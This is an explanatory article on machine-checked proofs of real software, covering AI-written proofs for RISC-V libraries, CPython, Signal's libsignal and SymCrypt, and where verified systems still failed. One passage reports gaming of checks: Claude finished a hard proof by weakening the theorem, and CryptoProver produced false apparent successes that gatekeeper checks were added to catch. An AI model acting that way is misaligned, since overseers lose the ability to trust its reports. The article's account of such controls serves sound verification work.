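It is harder to predict how much work it would take to verify the rest of the world's software. The 239 entry points are about 3% of the 7,000 that Anthropic uses to test its models. At the same average length, proofs for all 7,000 would total more than five billion lines. The average could fall as programs share more proofs, or rise because the remaining programs are harder to verify. The 239 are the ones Claude managed to verify, and the list of programs it could not verify suggests that difficulty varies a good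 deal.

### A Linux decompressor and a Python interpreter

Two other parts of the project covered more than crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code meets RFC 1950, the standard that defines the zlib format. For example, the standard requires the first two bytes of the compressed data, read as one number, to be a multiple of 31. Many zlib files begin with the bytes 120 and 156, and 120 × 256 + 156 is 30,876, which is 31 × 996. The data must also end with a checksum of the original content. A decompressor has to check both the first two bytes and the checksum.

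A decompressor that ignored the checksum would not crash as a result, so it could still satisfy the no-crash theorem. It could also satisfy lean-zip's round-trip theorem, because lean-zip's own compressor always writes a correct checksum. A proof that the decompressor follows the zlib standard rules out this omission. Such a proof is possible because people had already specified the zlib format precisely. Few of the 123 libraries are likely to have a standard that covers everything they do.

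The second result concerns a new interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language. Its proof uses Verus and therefore depends on an SMT solver. The difficulty was deciding what to prove, because Python has no precise written definition. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that "Python" in practice means the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code. The proof could therefore only show that the new interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour, and somebody still had to check whether that description was right.

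OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and CPython produced matching results for 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining 850 or so programs involved known edge cases.

However, random programs can easily miss a rare error. If multiplication goes wrong only when the result is exactly 2^63, a random program will almost never trigger the bug, but a proof that multiplication is correct has to cover every result, including that one.

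The proof, on the other hand, can't detect errors in the specification itself, so the researchers also needed to test the interpreter against CPython. For example, integer division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python, which rounds down, but −3 in C. If the formal description had followed C, an interpreter that returned −3 would have had a valid proof, but comparing it with CPython on random programs would have exposed the mistake within minutes.

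### Copying CPython into Lean

Andrews and Zhang worked on CPython itself instead of writing a new interpreter. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Before trying to prove anything about a copy, the agents run both it and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that didn't write the copy then has to accept the work.

One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers are in a range. For the numbers from 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, which is correct because the numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The difficult case is a range from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. The distance between these is too large for a signed 64-bit number, so the C code switches to unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around at 2^64. Lean's integers never wrap around. If the Lean copy had used them directly, a proof about the copy might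 not have applied to the C function, so the agent defined addition and subtraction that wrap around as they do in C. The proofs also assume that the step isn't 0, so any code that calls the function has to check this first.

By 9 November 2026, reviewers had accepted copies of 4,071 functions. The work covered 16% of CPython and had led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

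Lean checks every proof about a copy, but the weak point is the match between the copy and the C code, which is checked only by tests and a second model's review. The RISC-V proofs don't have this weakness because they are about the compiled program's own instructions. However, Andrews and Zhang can work on one function at a time, and a theorem about a single function is much easier to read than a statement about 18,000 instructions.

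### Where the no-crash guarantee stops

The theorems hold for programs running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the parts of Linux that the programs use. Real use differs from this model in several ways:

| In the theorem | In ordinary use | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | Servers often run many threads | Two threads free the same block of memory |
| All libraries are built into the program | Programs load shared libraries when they start | The installed version differs from the verified one |
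| A fixed amount of memory | The amount varies | A request for memory fails where it succeeded in the model |
| The code that 239 entry points reach | Applications call other functions and choose other settings | The bug is in a function that no test calls |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Some files are larger | A size calculation overflows |
| RISC-V | Mostly x86 and Arm | The same source code behaves differently |

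The last row matters because a correct proof for RISC-V can leave bugs undetected on x86. A bug in C code usually affects every processor, but C leaves some choices to the platform. Suppose a program uses a character c as a position in a table of 256 entries, and c is the byte 200. On RISC-V under Linux, plain characters run from 0 to 255, so the program reads entry 200. On x86 they run from −128 to 127, so the same byte counts as −56, and the program reads memory 56 places before the start of the table.

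How much the other conditions matter depends on the application. A command-line tool that converts small files in a single thread is quite close to the model, but a web server that uses the same library from dozens of threads is not, so its operators would be wrong to conclude that the library can't crash there. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified". Calling these libraries "verified" without stating the conditions would mislead most users.

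### An x86 program with glibc

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. In mid-September 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began using AI models, guided by human experts, to verify x86 programs that use glibc. Leip announced the first results on 30 October and believes that theirs is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of such a program.

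x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc is much more complicated than musl. Before a plain C program reaches `main`, the function where its own code starts, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. Some of this start-up code chooses the fastest version of each common routine for the processor it finds. One such routine, `strcmp`, compares two pieces of text. musl's version compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches. The version that glibc chose on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps and 12 places where it can return.

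Fast versions like this one compare many bytes at once, so they may read past the end of a text. This is harmless if the extra bytes don't affect the result and the read stays within memory the program is allowed to access. A rule against every read past the end would reject the routine, even though the routine satisfies the definition by Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, which requires that code not be influenced by memory it cannot reach. The proof must therefore show that each such read is harmless.

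Zellic's Lean proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including its memory use, input and output. The theorem is that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash during start-up, before `main`, but still restricts what the program may have printed. Because it allows start-up crashes, it is weaker in that respect than the RISC-V theorems, which require a normal exit.

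The theorem also assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and that the processor is the same as the one in Zellic's test machine. The processor matters because glibc might choose another version of `strcmp` on a different one, and that version would need its own proof.

Leip describes the release as a research preview of a framework meant for many programs. Anthropic and Theorem verified far more programs on a simpler platform, while Zellic and V12 have so far focused on making the platform realistic. Even Zellic and V12's model covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs, so neither project's theorems apply to the dynamically linked x86 programs that most people run.

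## Proofs of cryptographic security in shipped code

A messaging program that never crashes can still send its messages in a form that an eavesdropper can read. Proving that the messages stay secret takes results about three layers, and as PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* points out, each layer calls for different properties and different tools:

- The protocol is the set of rules for what two devices send each other and how they derive their keys. The claim to prove is that somebody who controls the network cannot read the conversation.
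- The protocol uses algorithms, such as an encryption method, and most of these have a public standard. The claim is that the code computes what the standard prescribes.
- The compiled program has to do what the source code describes.

The messaging app Signal shows why the three results have to fit together. In a simplified version of its protocol, two phones compute each message's key from the previous one, kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ), and then delete the old key. F is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so a thief who finds k₅ on a phone can compute k₆ but not k₄. Earlier messages therefore stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The phones also regularly agree on a fresh secret and mix it into the next key. This provides post-compromise security, meaning that a thief who copied a key but no longer has access to the phone can't read later messages, because he doesn't know the fresh secret.

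A proof about these rules assumes that the phones delete old keys. But a programmer may forget to delete them, or a compiler may remove the deletion code because the program never reads that memory again. The thief can then read old messages, even though the proof about the protocol is still correct.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. Messages are expressions such as enc(m, k), the message m encrypted with the key k, and the attacker can work only by fixed rules. One rule lets anyone who has both enc(m, k) and k get m. The attacker can read, block, change and send messages at will, but can learn nothing about m from enc(m, k) without k.

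Many attacks work without breaking the encryption. Suppose Alice and Bob send each other public keys and derive a shared key from them. An attacker in the middle can replace both public keys with their own, share one key with Alice and another with Bob, and read every message while passing it on. Tools such as ProVerif find attacks like this automatically, but they treat encryption as perfect, so they would miss a flaw in the encryption itself, even one that revealed the first half of every message.

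The rules also have to match what the real algorithms guarantee. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, combines an older key exchange based on elliptic curves with ML-KEM, a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Alice uses Bob's public key to create a random secret and a ciphertext from which only Bob can recover it. Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* describes an attack that the usual security requirement for such algorithms doesn't exclude. An attacker who has stolen one of Bob's private keys recovers the secret that Alice created for it, then repackages that secret for another of Bob's keys. Stealing one key therefore compromises all the others, even future ones. The attack is impossible with Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM, so Signal's users were safe from it. But the specification hadn't stated everything the protocol needed from its algorithms, and Signal published a new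 version.

In a computational proof, the attacker is any program with limited running time that works on actual bits. The theorem limits how often the attacker can succeed, rather than assuming that the cryptography is perfect. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a key with ML-KEM, and Alice uses it to encrypt one message. An attacker A that only listens chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁, sees the encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. A's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses m₁ when the message is m₁ and when it is m₀. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker that is always right.

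The proof goes from m₀ to m₁ in small changes:

1. Alice encrypts m₀ with the real key.
2. Alice encrypts m₀ with a random key that has nothing to do with the exchange.
3. Alice encrypts m₁ with a random key.
4. Alice encrypts m₁ with the real key.

A's behaviour can differ between the first and last situations by no more than the sum of the differences along the way, which gives the bound

Adv_message(A) ≤ Adv_KEM(B₁) + Adv_enc(C) + Adv_KEM(B₂)

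In words, A's success at reading messages is limited by how well three other programs, all built from A, do their own tasks. B₁ and B₂ try to distinguish ML-KEM's keys from random ones, and C tries to break the encryption when the key is random. B₁ is easy to build. It receives a key that is either real or random, encrypts m₀ with it, passes the result to A and outputs A's guess. If A behaves differently in situations 1 and 2, B₁ can distinguish real keys from random ones.

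With q separate conversations, the right-hand side is multiplied by q. If each of the three terms is at most 2^−100 and there are 2^40 conversations, A's advantage is at most 3 × 2^−60, or less than one in 10^17.

Nobody has proved that the terms on the right are small. For ML-KEM, this depends on how hard it is to solve the learning with errors problem. The attacker gets a long list of equations in unknown whole numbers, all using remainders after division by 3,329, and each equation is off by a small random amount. School algebra would find the unknowns if the equations were exact, but no known method is fast enough when they contain errors. A proof that no fast method exists would also show that P ≠ NP, so cryptographers have to assume the problem is hard, based on many people having failed to find an attack.

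### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The system, AlphaProof Code, worked on libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The researchers linked this library into a small command-line program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). They compiled version 0.105.4 of the library with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit Arm Linux, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

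The researchers and several AI models first turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The theorems rely on a machine-code semantics for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base, as in the RISC-V proofs.

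Agents running on Google's model Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs on their own. A gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent couldn't finish a hard proof by weakening the theorem, as Claude did in the CertiCoq project. This kind of control seems necessary. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which wrote Verus proofs for two widely used libraries under contracts that people had fixed. Some of its apparent successes were false. Its gates reject any change that weakens a claim, adds something to the trusted base or breaks another module, but its developers acknowledge that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating they anticipated.

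The Signal project took four weeks. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics that users have to trust. The kernel checks the proof, so nobody needs to read it, but somebody does need to read the 26,000 trusted lines, which are difficult to read. The agents also picked out about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. That saves time, but it would be a mistake to let the agents decide which of the trusted lines people read.

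The project proved ten theorems about PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet, Signal's current method of renewing keys. EconoTimes distinguishes two groups of results:

| Kind of proof | Attacker | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Has only ordinary computers | Confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security |
| Symbolic | Gets a quantum computer in the future | Secrecy of the handshake |

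The proofs turned up no new flaws in the parts they cover. To check that the theorems could fail, the researchers put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies of the program. For each copy, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is much better evidence than a failed proof attempt, which could mean only that the prover wasn't good enough. But the check used just two known bugs and didn't test the computational theorems.

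Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Nasrabadi's doctoral dissertation (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework that verifies security properties of protocol implementations in machine code compiled for Arm and RISC-V. The work by Chaudhuri and colleagues is new mainly in the size and importance of the program.

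### What the Signal proof leaves out

The proof does not cover key generation. Every theorem would still be true if a phone's random numbers were so poor that it could produce only a million different keys, even though an attacker could try them all.

The theorems also don't cover side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use. This seems to be a matter of scope, since other projects have proved that machine code has no timing leaks. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) list 36 proofs about assembly routines for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. The proofs establish functional correctness, memory safety and running times that don't depend on secrets. But each proof covers a single routine, which is much smaller than a messaging protocol.

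The project leaves group chats, the use of one account on several devices, and the Android and iPhone apps for later work. The researchers expect their results to apply to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, and even then the apps contain a lot of other code. For example, an app could copy decrypted messages into an unprotected backup without violating any of the ten theorems. WhatsApp also uses Signal's protocol, but the project didn't include its software.

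VPNLab.io notes that the method is expensive. Google told *Wired* that it needs a lot of computation, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

### Translating Rust into Lean

Several other projects prove theorems about source code, which is much easier to reason about than machine code if the language is Rust. Suppose a and b are references to numbers in memory, and a function does the following:

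```
*a = 1;  *b = 2;  return *a
```

In C, the function returns 1 if a and b refer to different places and 2 if they refer to the same place, so a proof has to track which places overlap. Safe Rust doesn't allow two references to the same place at the same time if the program can write through either of them, so the Rust version always returns 1.

A tool called Aeneas uses this rule to translate Rust into Lean functions that don't refer to memory. If a Rust function changes an array in place, its Lean translation takes an array and returns a new one. The translation can also return a failure, because Rust programs stop with a "panic" on errors such as a read past the end of an array. A second tool, hax, translates Rust into Lean, Rocq and F*.

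Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses Aeneas to verify code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. One of the verified functions is the number-theoretic transform, which ML-KEM uses to quickly multiply polynomials with 256 coefficients. It repeatedly takes two coefficients x and y and replaces them with x + zy and x − zy, where z is a power of 17 and the arithmetic is modulo 3,329. For x = 5, y = 100 and z = 17, the results are 1,705 and −1,695, which becomes 1,634 after adding 3,329. The Rust code stores each coefficient in 16 bits, but a product of two coefficients can exceed 11 million, which needs 24 bits. An error in handling these products might affect only rare inputs.

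The specification is a Lean version of the standard's description, with the same three nested loops, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. The team can also run it on the standard's official test cases. The theorem is that if the array holds a valid polynomial, the translated Rust function doesn't panic and returns the result that the specification gives. AI agents help draft the specifications and write most of the proofs, but they don't need to change the Rust code. Microsoft has released complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in current test versions of Windows.

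Users of these proofs have to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and some short hand-written models of special processor instructions, but one theorem can cover several kinds of processor. SymCrypt runs different code depending on which fast instructions the processor has, so Microsoft translates each version and combines the results into a single Lean model. AlphaProof Code's theorems are about one compiled program for one instruction set. A new compiler version would produce a different program, so the agents would have to repair the proof even if the source code had not changed.

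SymCrypt's proofs show that the code follows the standard but not that a protocol using it is secure. Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean, aims to prove both. Lean FRO runs it with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, physicist Max Tegmark's organisation. Tegmark's slides divide the work into verifying protocols and verifying functions. Their example of a function comes from a Curve25519 library that splits each large number into five 64-bit words, a technique that Fiat Cryptography automates. For the protocol work, the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Security properties* takes its definitions of authentication and forward secrecy for PQXDH from Cryspen's earlier analysis. AlphaProof Code reached much of the same goal first. A proof about the source code would still be useful, since Signal's developers could maintain it as the code changes,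 and it would be a second check on specifications that a different team wrote.

Signal's developers already use proofs while designing and changing their code. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the company Cryspen helped them design a new ratchet, the part of the protocol that renews keys. Cryspen helped Signal's engineers write the first ProVerif models, which the engineers then changed themselves to check whether each new design idea broke a security property. Cryspen also used hax and F* to prove that the core of the new Rust code never panics and that its results have certain properties. In a messaging app, anyone who could trigger a panic with a malformed message could crash the recipient's program. Both sets of proofs rerun automatically whenever someone changes the code. They cover little of Signal's code beyond the new core, and verifying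 parts of a library doesn't protect against mistakes in the rest, such as the bugs that Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports in Cryspen's libraries.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, give the most candid account of the difficulties. Their company, Runtime Verification, translated parts of two cryptographic projects, Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. One function in Plonky3 decides how far to shrink a problem in each round. An AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about it:

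- The function never shrinks the problem by more than a fixed maximum.
- It never shrinks the problem below its final size.

Both are upper limits, so a function that always returned 0 and never shrank anything would satisfy them. The second theorem covers only rounds in which no further input is due to be added to the calculation. These are useful safety conditions, but they do not come close to establishing functional correctness.

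In the first half of 2026, AI provers did well on routine arithmetic and on following a program's branches, but people still had to find loop invariants, choose the right algebraic lemmas and decide what to assume about outside code. That has probably changed, since DeepMind's agents would likely have had to find many loop invariants to verify libsignal's machine code. Translation problems may last longer. Klaus and colleagues cite an analysis showing that hax's output doesn't always behave like the original Rust, so they used hax only for simple functions. When a tool couldn't translate a function, they sometimes verified a simpler rewrite instead, which means someone has to check that the two versions agree. Their pipeline also can't handle "unsafe" Rust, code where the programmer turns off some of the language's checks. Runtime Verification plans to join Signal Shot, according to its *From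 Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

### When an assumption weakens

A computational proof assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and that problem may turn out to be easier than people thought. For ML-KEM, the problem is solving equations with small errors. This amounts to finding which point of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, is closest to a given position.

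The lattices in ML-KEM follow a repeating pattern, which keeps keys short but gives attackers something to exploit. Suppose somebody used this pattern to build a quantum algorithm that finds the closest grid point in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than 2^n. If the algorithm took n^(log₂ n) steps, it would need 2^100 steps for n = 1,024, compared with 2^1,024 for an exponential method. Larger keys, the usual defense against a better attack, would then help much less than before. Doubling n would raise the quasi-polynomial figure only to 2^121, but it would raise the exponential figure to 2^2,048.

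If the algorithm let somebody with a quantum computer tell ML-KEM's keys from random ones with an advantage of 1/2, the two KEM terms in the bound on A's advantage would add up to 1. An advantage can't exceed 1, so the bound would still be true but would no longer rule anything out. Lean would still accept the proof, because no step in it is wrong.

AlphaProof Code's result about quantum attackers is symbolic and treats ML-KEM as perfect, so nothing in it would change if ML-KEM became weak. The elliptic curves in Signal's handshake wouldn't protect it in that case, because a large quantum computer could break them with the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Signal would have to replace ML-KEM, and the agents would have to prove the affected theorems again for the new code.

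## Failures of verified software outside the part that was proved

Cryptographers openly acknowledge that ML-KEM's security rests on an unproved assumption, one that many people study. Most of the faults found in verified software had more mundane causes, such as a counter that overflowed or a build script that skipped a proof.

### Skipped proofs in a cryptographic library

libcrux is Cryspen's partly verified cryptographic library in Rust, and its hpke-rs library implements a standard for encrypting messages to a public key. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine was a mix-up over byte order between versions of the code for different processors, which caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Another was a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs. Every encrypted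 message needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and the nonces depended on this counter. After 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion, it silently went back to zero and the nonces repeated.

The other four faults were in specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains them. ML-KEM shrinks some numbers to d bits and later expands them by multiplying by 3,329 and dividing by 2^d. To round to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before it divides, here 2^(d−1). The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right amount when shrinking a number, because that step divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 1, the correct result is (3,329 + 1)/2 = 1,665, but the specification gave 2,496.

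The Rust code used the correct formula, so any attempt to prove that it matched this specification should have failed. But the build accepted that proof without checking it, so the error remained from August 2024 to February 2026. The second fault was similar. The specification of encryption omitted the step that converts a polynomial back from the form that the number-theoretic transform produces, and the Rust code again did this correctly.

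The third fault was a false lemma, which stated that a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. A programmer had apparently copied it from the function for 1-bit numbers. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and no script in the project turned them on. The project's status page still listed the module as fully verified. The fourth fault was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which made some proofs about code for fast Intel instructions unsound.

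Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied to an earlier batch of findings with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan writes that bugs have repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components have stayed free of them. In nine years of HACL*, the developers twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and Symbolic Software responded by publishing the three ML-KEM faults.

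The two sides also argued about each other's conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and then adopted them. Cryspen later filed its own security advisories, and flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan's admission to *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories". Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. That is a reason to discount its harsher judgements, but anyone can check by arithmetic that the constant was wrong.

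Bhargavan's claim holds for the ML-KEM code that these three faults concern, since that code was correct. But anyone who relied on the status page had less assurance than they thought. Projects can fix this with fairly little work by running every proof automatically and publishing a list of what the proofs leave out. Kobeissi found the same kinds of fault in Amazon's verified cryptography and in Cryspen's, but the two projects differed significantly in how well they did these two things. A fault in hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the prover, would be harder to contain because it could affect every proof that uses the translation. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports gaps in hax too.

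### Networks, disks and crashed solvers

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

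Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. The verified code relied on assumptions that this layer didn't meet:

| Assumption | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each update arrives exactly once | The network duplicates a packet | An old update overwrites a newer one |
| One read returns a whole request | Only part of the request has arrived | The server crashes |
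| A crash never destroys saved data | The server erases its old snapshot before it has safely written the new one | Data is lost |
| A client's text contains no separators | A client puts a line break in a key | One command runs as two |
| The program never runs out of stack memory | A server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | Another server crashes while helping it catch up |

The last bug is a borderline case, because Rocq had generated the crashing function from verified code. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory the computation needed.

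Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. The code ensured this, but when the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of consistency didn't include this property. The other bug was in a Chapar test program, where an assertion repeated the condition of the "if" around it and so could never fail.

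The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a copy of the SMT solver Z3 that couldn't start, because its libraries were for a different kind of processor. When the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool didn't detect the error message and reported success. It would have accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. As with libcrux, nobody noticed that the check hadn't run. A simple precaution is to give the tools a false statement from time to time and make sure they reject it.

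In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Etcd, included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

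Of the 555 bugs in the same sample of reports, 390 were in storage code and management tools, and only 12, about 2%, were protocol bugs. Protocol bugs can be unusually damaging, but even a perfect proof of the protocol would have left nearly all the other bugs in place.

### The edges of CompCert

Csmith, a random-testing tool, found no bugs in the verified middle of the CompCert compiler. It writes a C program that has only one correct result, compiles it with several compilers and compares the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that Csmith found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

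In CompCert, it found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C source. One involved this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, presumably because it treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. The proof started from a later form of the program, which already contained the mistake. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part to cover such conversions.

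Two further bugs came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the instruction's 16-bit field (−32,768 to 32,767). The model omitted this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, which turns instructions into bits, rejected it, so no faulty program was produced.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found since. Again, none was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text. One version of the compiler printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit. A routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four kinds of processor. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academic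 work tends to concentrate on proof-assistant technicalities that caused none of these bugs, and that ordinary testing of the printing code would have caught many of them.

Proofs about finished machine code, like those for the RISC-V libraries and Signal, don't depend on this printing stage.

### How the faults divide

| Study | Unverified code | Specification, proof or processor model | Verification tools | Proved part |
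|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobeissi | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues (CompCert only) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The faults total 37, and none was in the proved part unless the stack overflow is counted there. The table leaves out a few crashes in CompCert itself.

The zeros deserve different amounts of confidence. Csmith was designed to find bugs in the middle of a compiler and found them in every other compiler it tested, so finding none in that part of CompCert is strong evidence that the proof worked. Fonseca and colleagues spent months on protocols, so their zero is good evidence too. The zero for libcrux is weaker evidence, because some of the code that its developers listed as verified had unchecked proofs, so the proved part was smaller than it looked.

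The counts also don't show how likely a verified program is to fail. A program can have most of its bugs in a small unverified wrapper and still be safer than the code it replaced. But the counts suggest where reviewers should look first. Fonseca and colleagues note that the faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, and their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

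### An attack that the Wi-Fi proofs allowed

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved its central handshake secure in 2005. The handshake has four messages, through which a phone and a router agree on a fresh key. The attack works as follows:

1. The phone receives message 3, installs the key and starts counting its nonces from the beginning.
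2. It sends message 4 to confirm, but an attacker between the two devices blocks it.
3. The router assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its nonces.

The phone now encrypts new data with nonces it has already used. WPA2's encryption combines each message m with a stream of bits s that depends only on the key and the nonce, so the ciphertext is c = m ⊕ s, where ⊕ means that a bit is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If two messages share a nonce, they share s, which cancels out:

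c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who can guess m₁, which might be a standard greeting at the start of a connection, can therefore compute m₂ without learning the key.

The 2005 theorems remain true. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that they state that the key stays secret and each side knows whom it is talking to, and that the attack violates neither property. The proofs didn't model when a device installs the key, so they couldn't rule out a device installing it twice.

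Following the standard made devices more vulnerable. Windows and iOS violated it by refusing a repeated message 3, which protected them from this version of the attack but not from a related one. Some Linux and Android devices were the most vulnerable because their software erased the key from memory after installing it, apparently prompted by a remark in the standard, so the second installation used an all-zero key.

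The first repairs didn't work either. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the two researchers found new variants that got around both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes repeated messages, key installation and a power-saving mode that some variants exploit. Symbolic models usually treat encryption as perfect, but this one lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces. The prover finds the attacks when the model has no countermeasures, and proves that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are added.

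The Wi-Fi standard has more than 3,000 pages, so any model must leave out most of it. Tolmach and Klaus accept that a deliberately abstract model may suit a protocol, but say someone must then show that it represents all the relevant behaviour of the real system. For WPA2, nobody knew repeated messages were relevant until the attack appeared.

### Leaks and errors in the hardware

Even a proof about machine code assumes that the processor behaves like its model. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a difference between the two. Suppose a program contains this line, where a cautious programmer has included the length test:

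```
if i < |p| then t := table[64 × p[i]]
```

In the usual model, the processor finishes the test before it does anything else, so it never reads past the end of p. A real processor saves time by predicting the result and continuing before the test finishes. An attacker first supplies many valid values of i, so that the processor predicts success, and then supplies one that is too large. The processor again predicts success, reads a secret byte b beyond the end of p and loads entry 64 × b of the table. When the test fails, the processor discards the results, but the table entry stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who can time reads from the table can then work out b, because that entry loads faster than the others.

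Every register and memory location ends up as the model predicts, so a proof that the program returns correct results still holds on the real chip. But a proof of secrecy fails if the attacker can measure time, and a model without a cache cannot represent leaks through cache timing.

Rowhammer is a more basic failure because it breaks an assumption behind nearly every proof about software, that memory keeps its contents until the program or a device writes to it. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges in rows, and reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charges in its neighbours. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that this could flip bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, researchers at Google used such flips to take control of a Linux computer by altering the table that determines which memory a program may use. When bits flip this way, code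 that was proved correct can violate any theorem about it, including seL4's guarantee that programs can't change data without permission.

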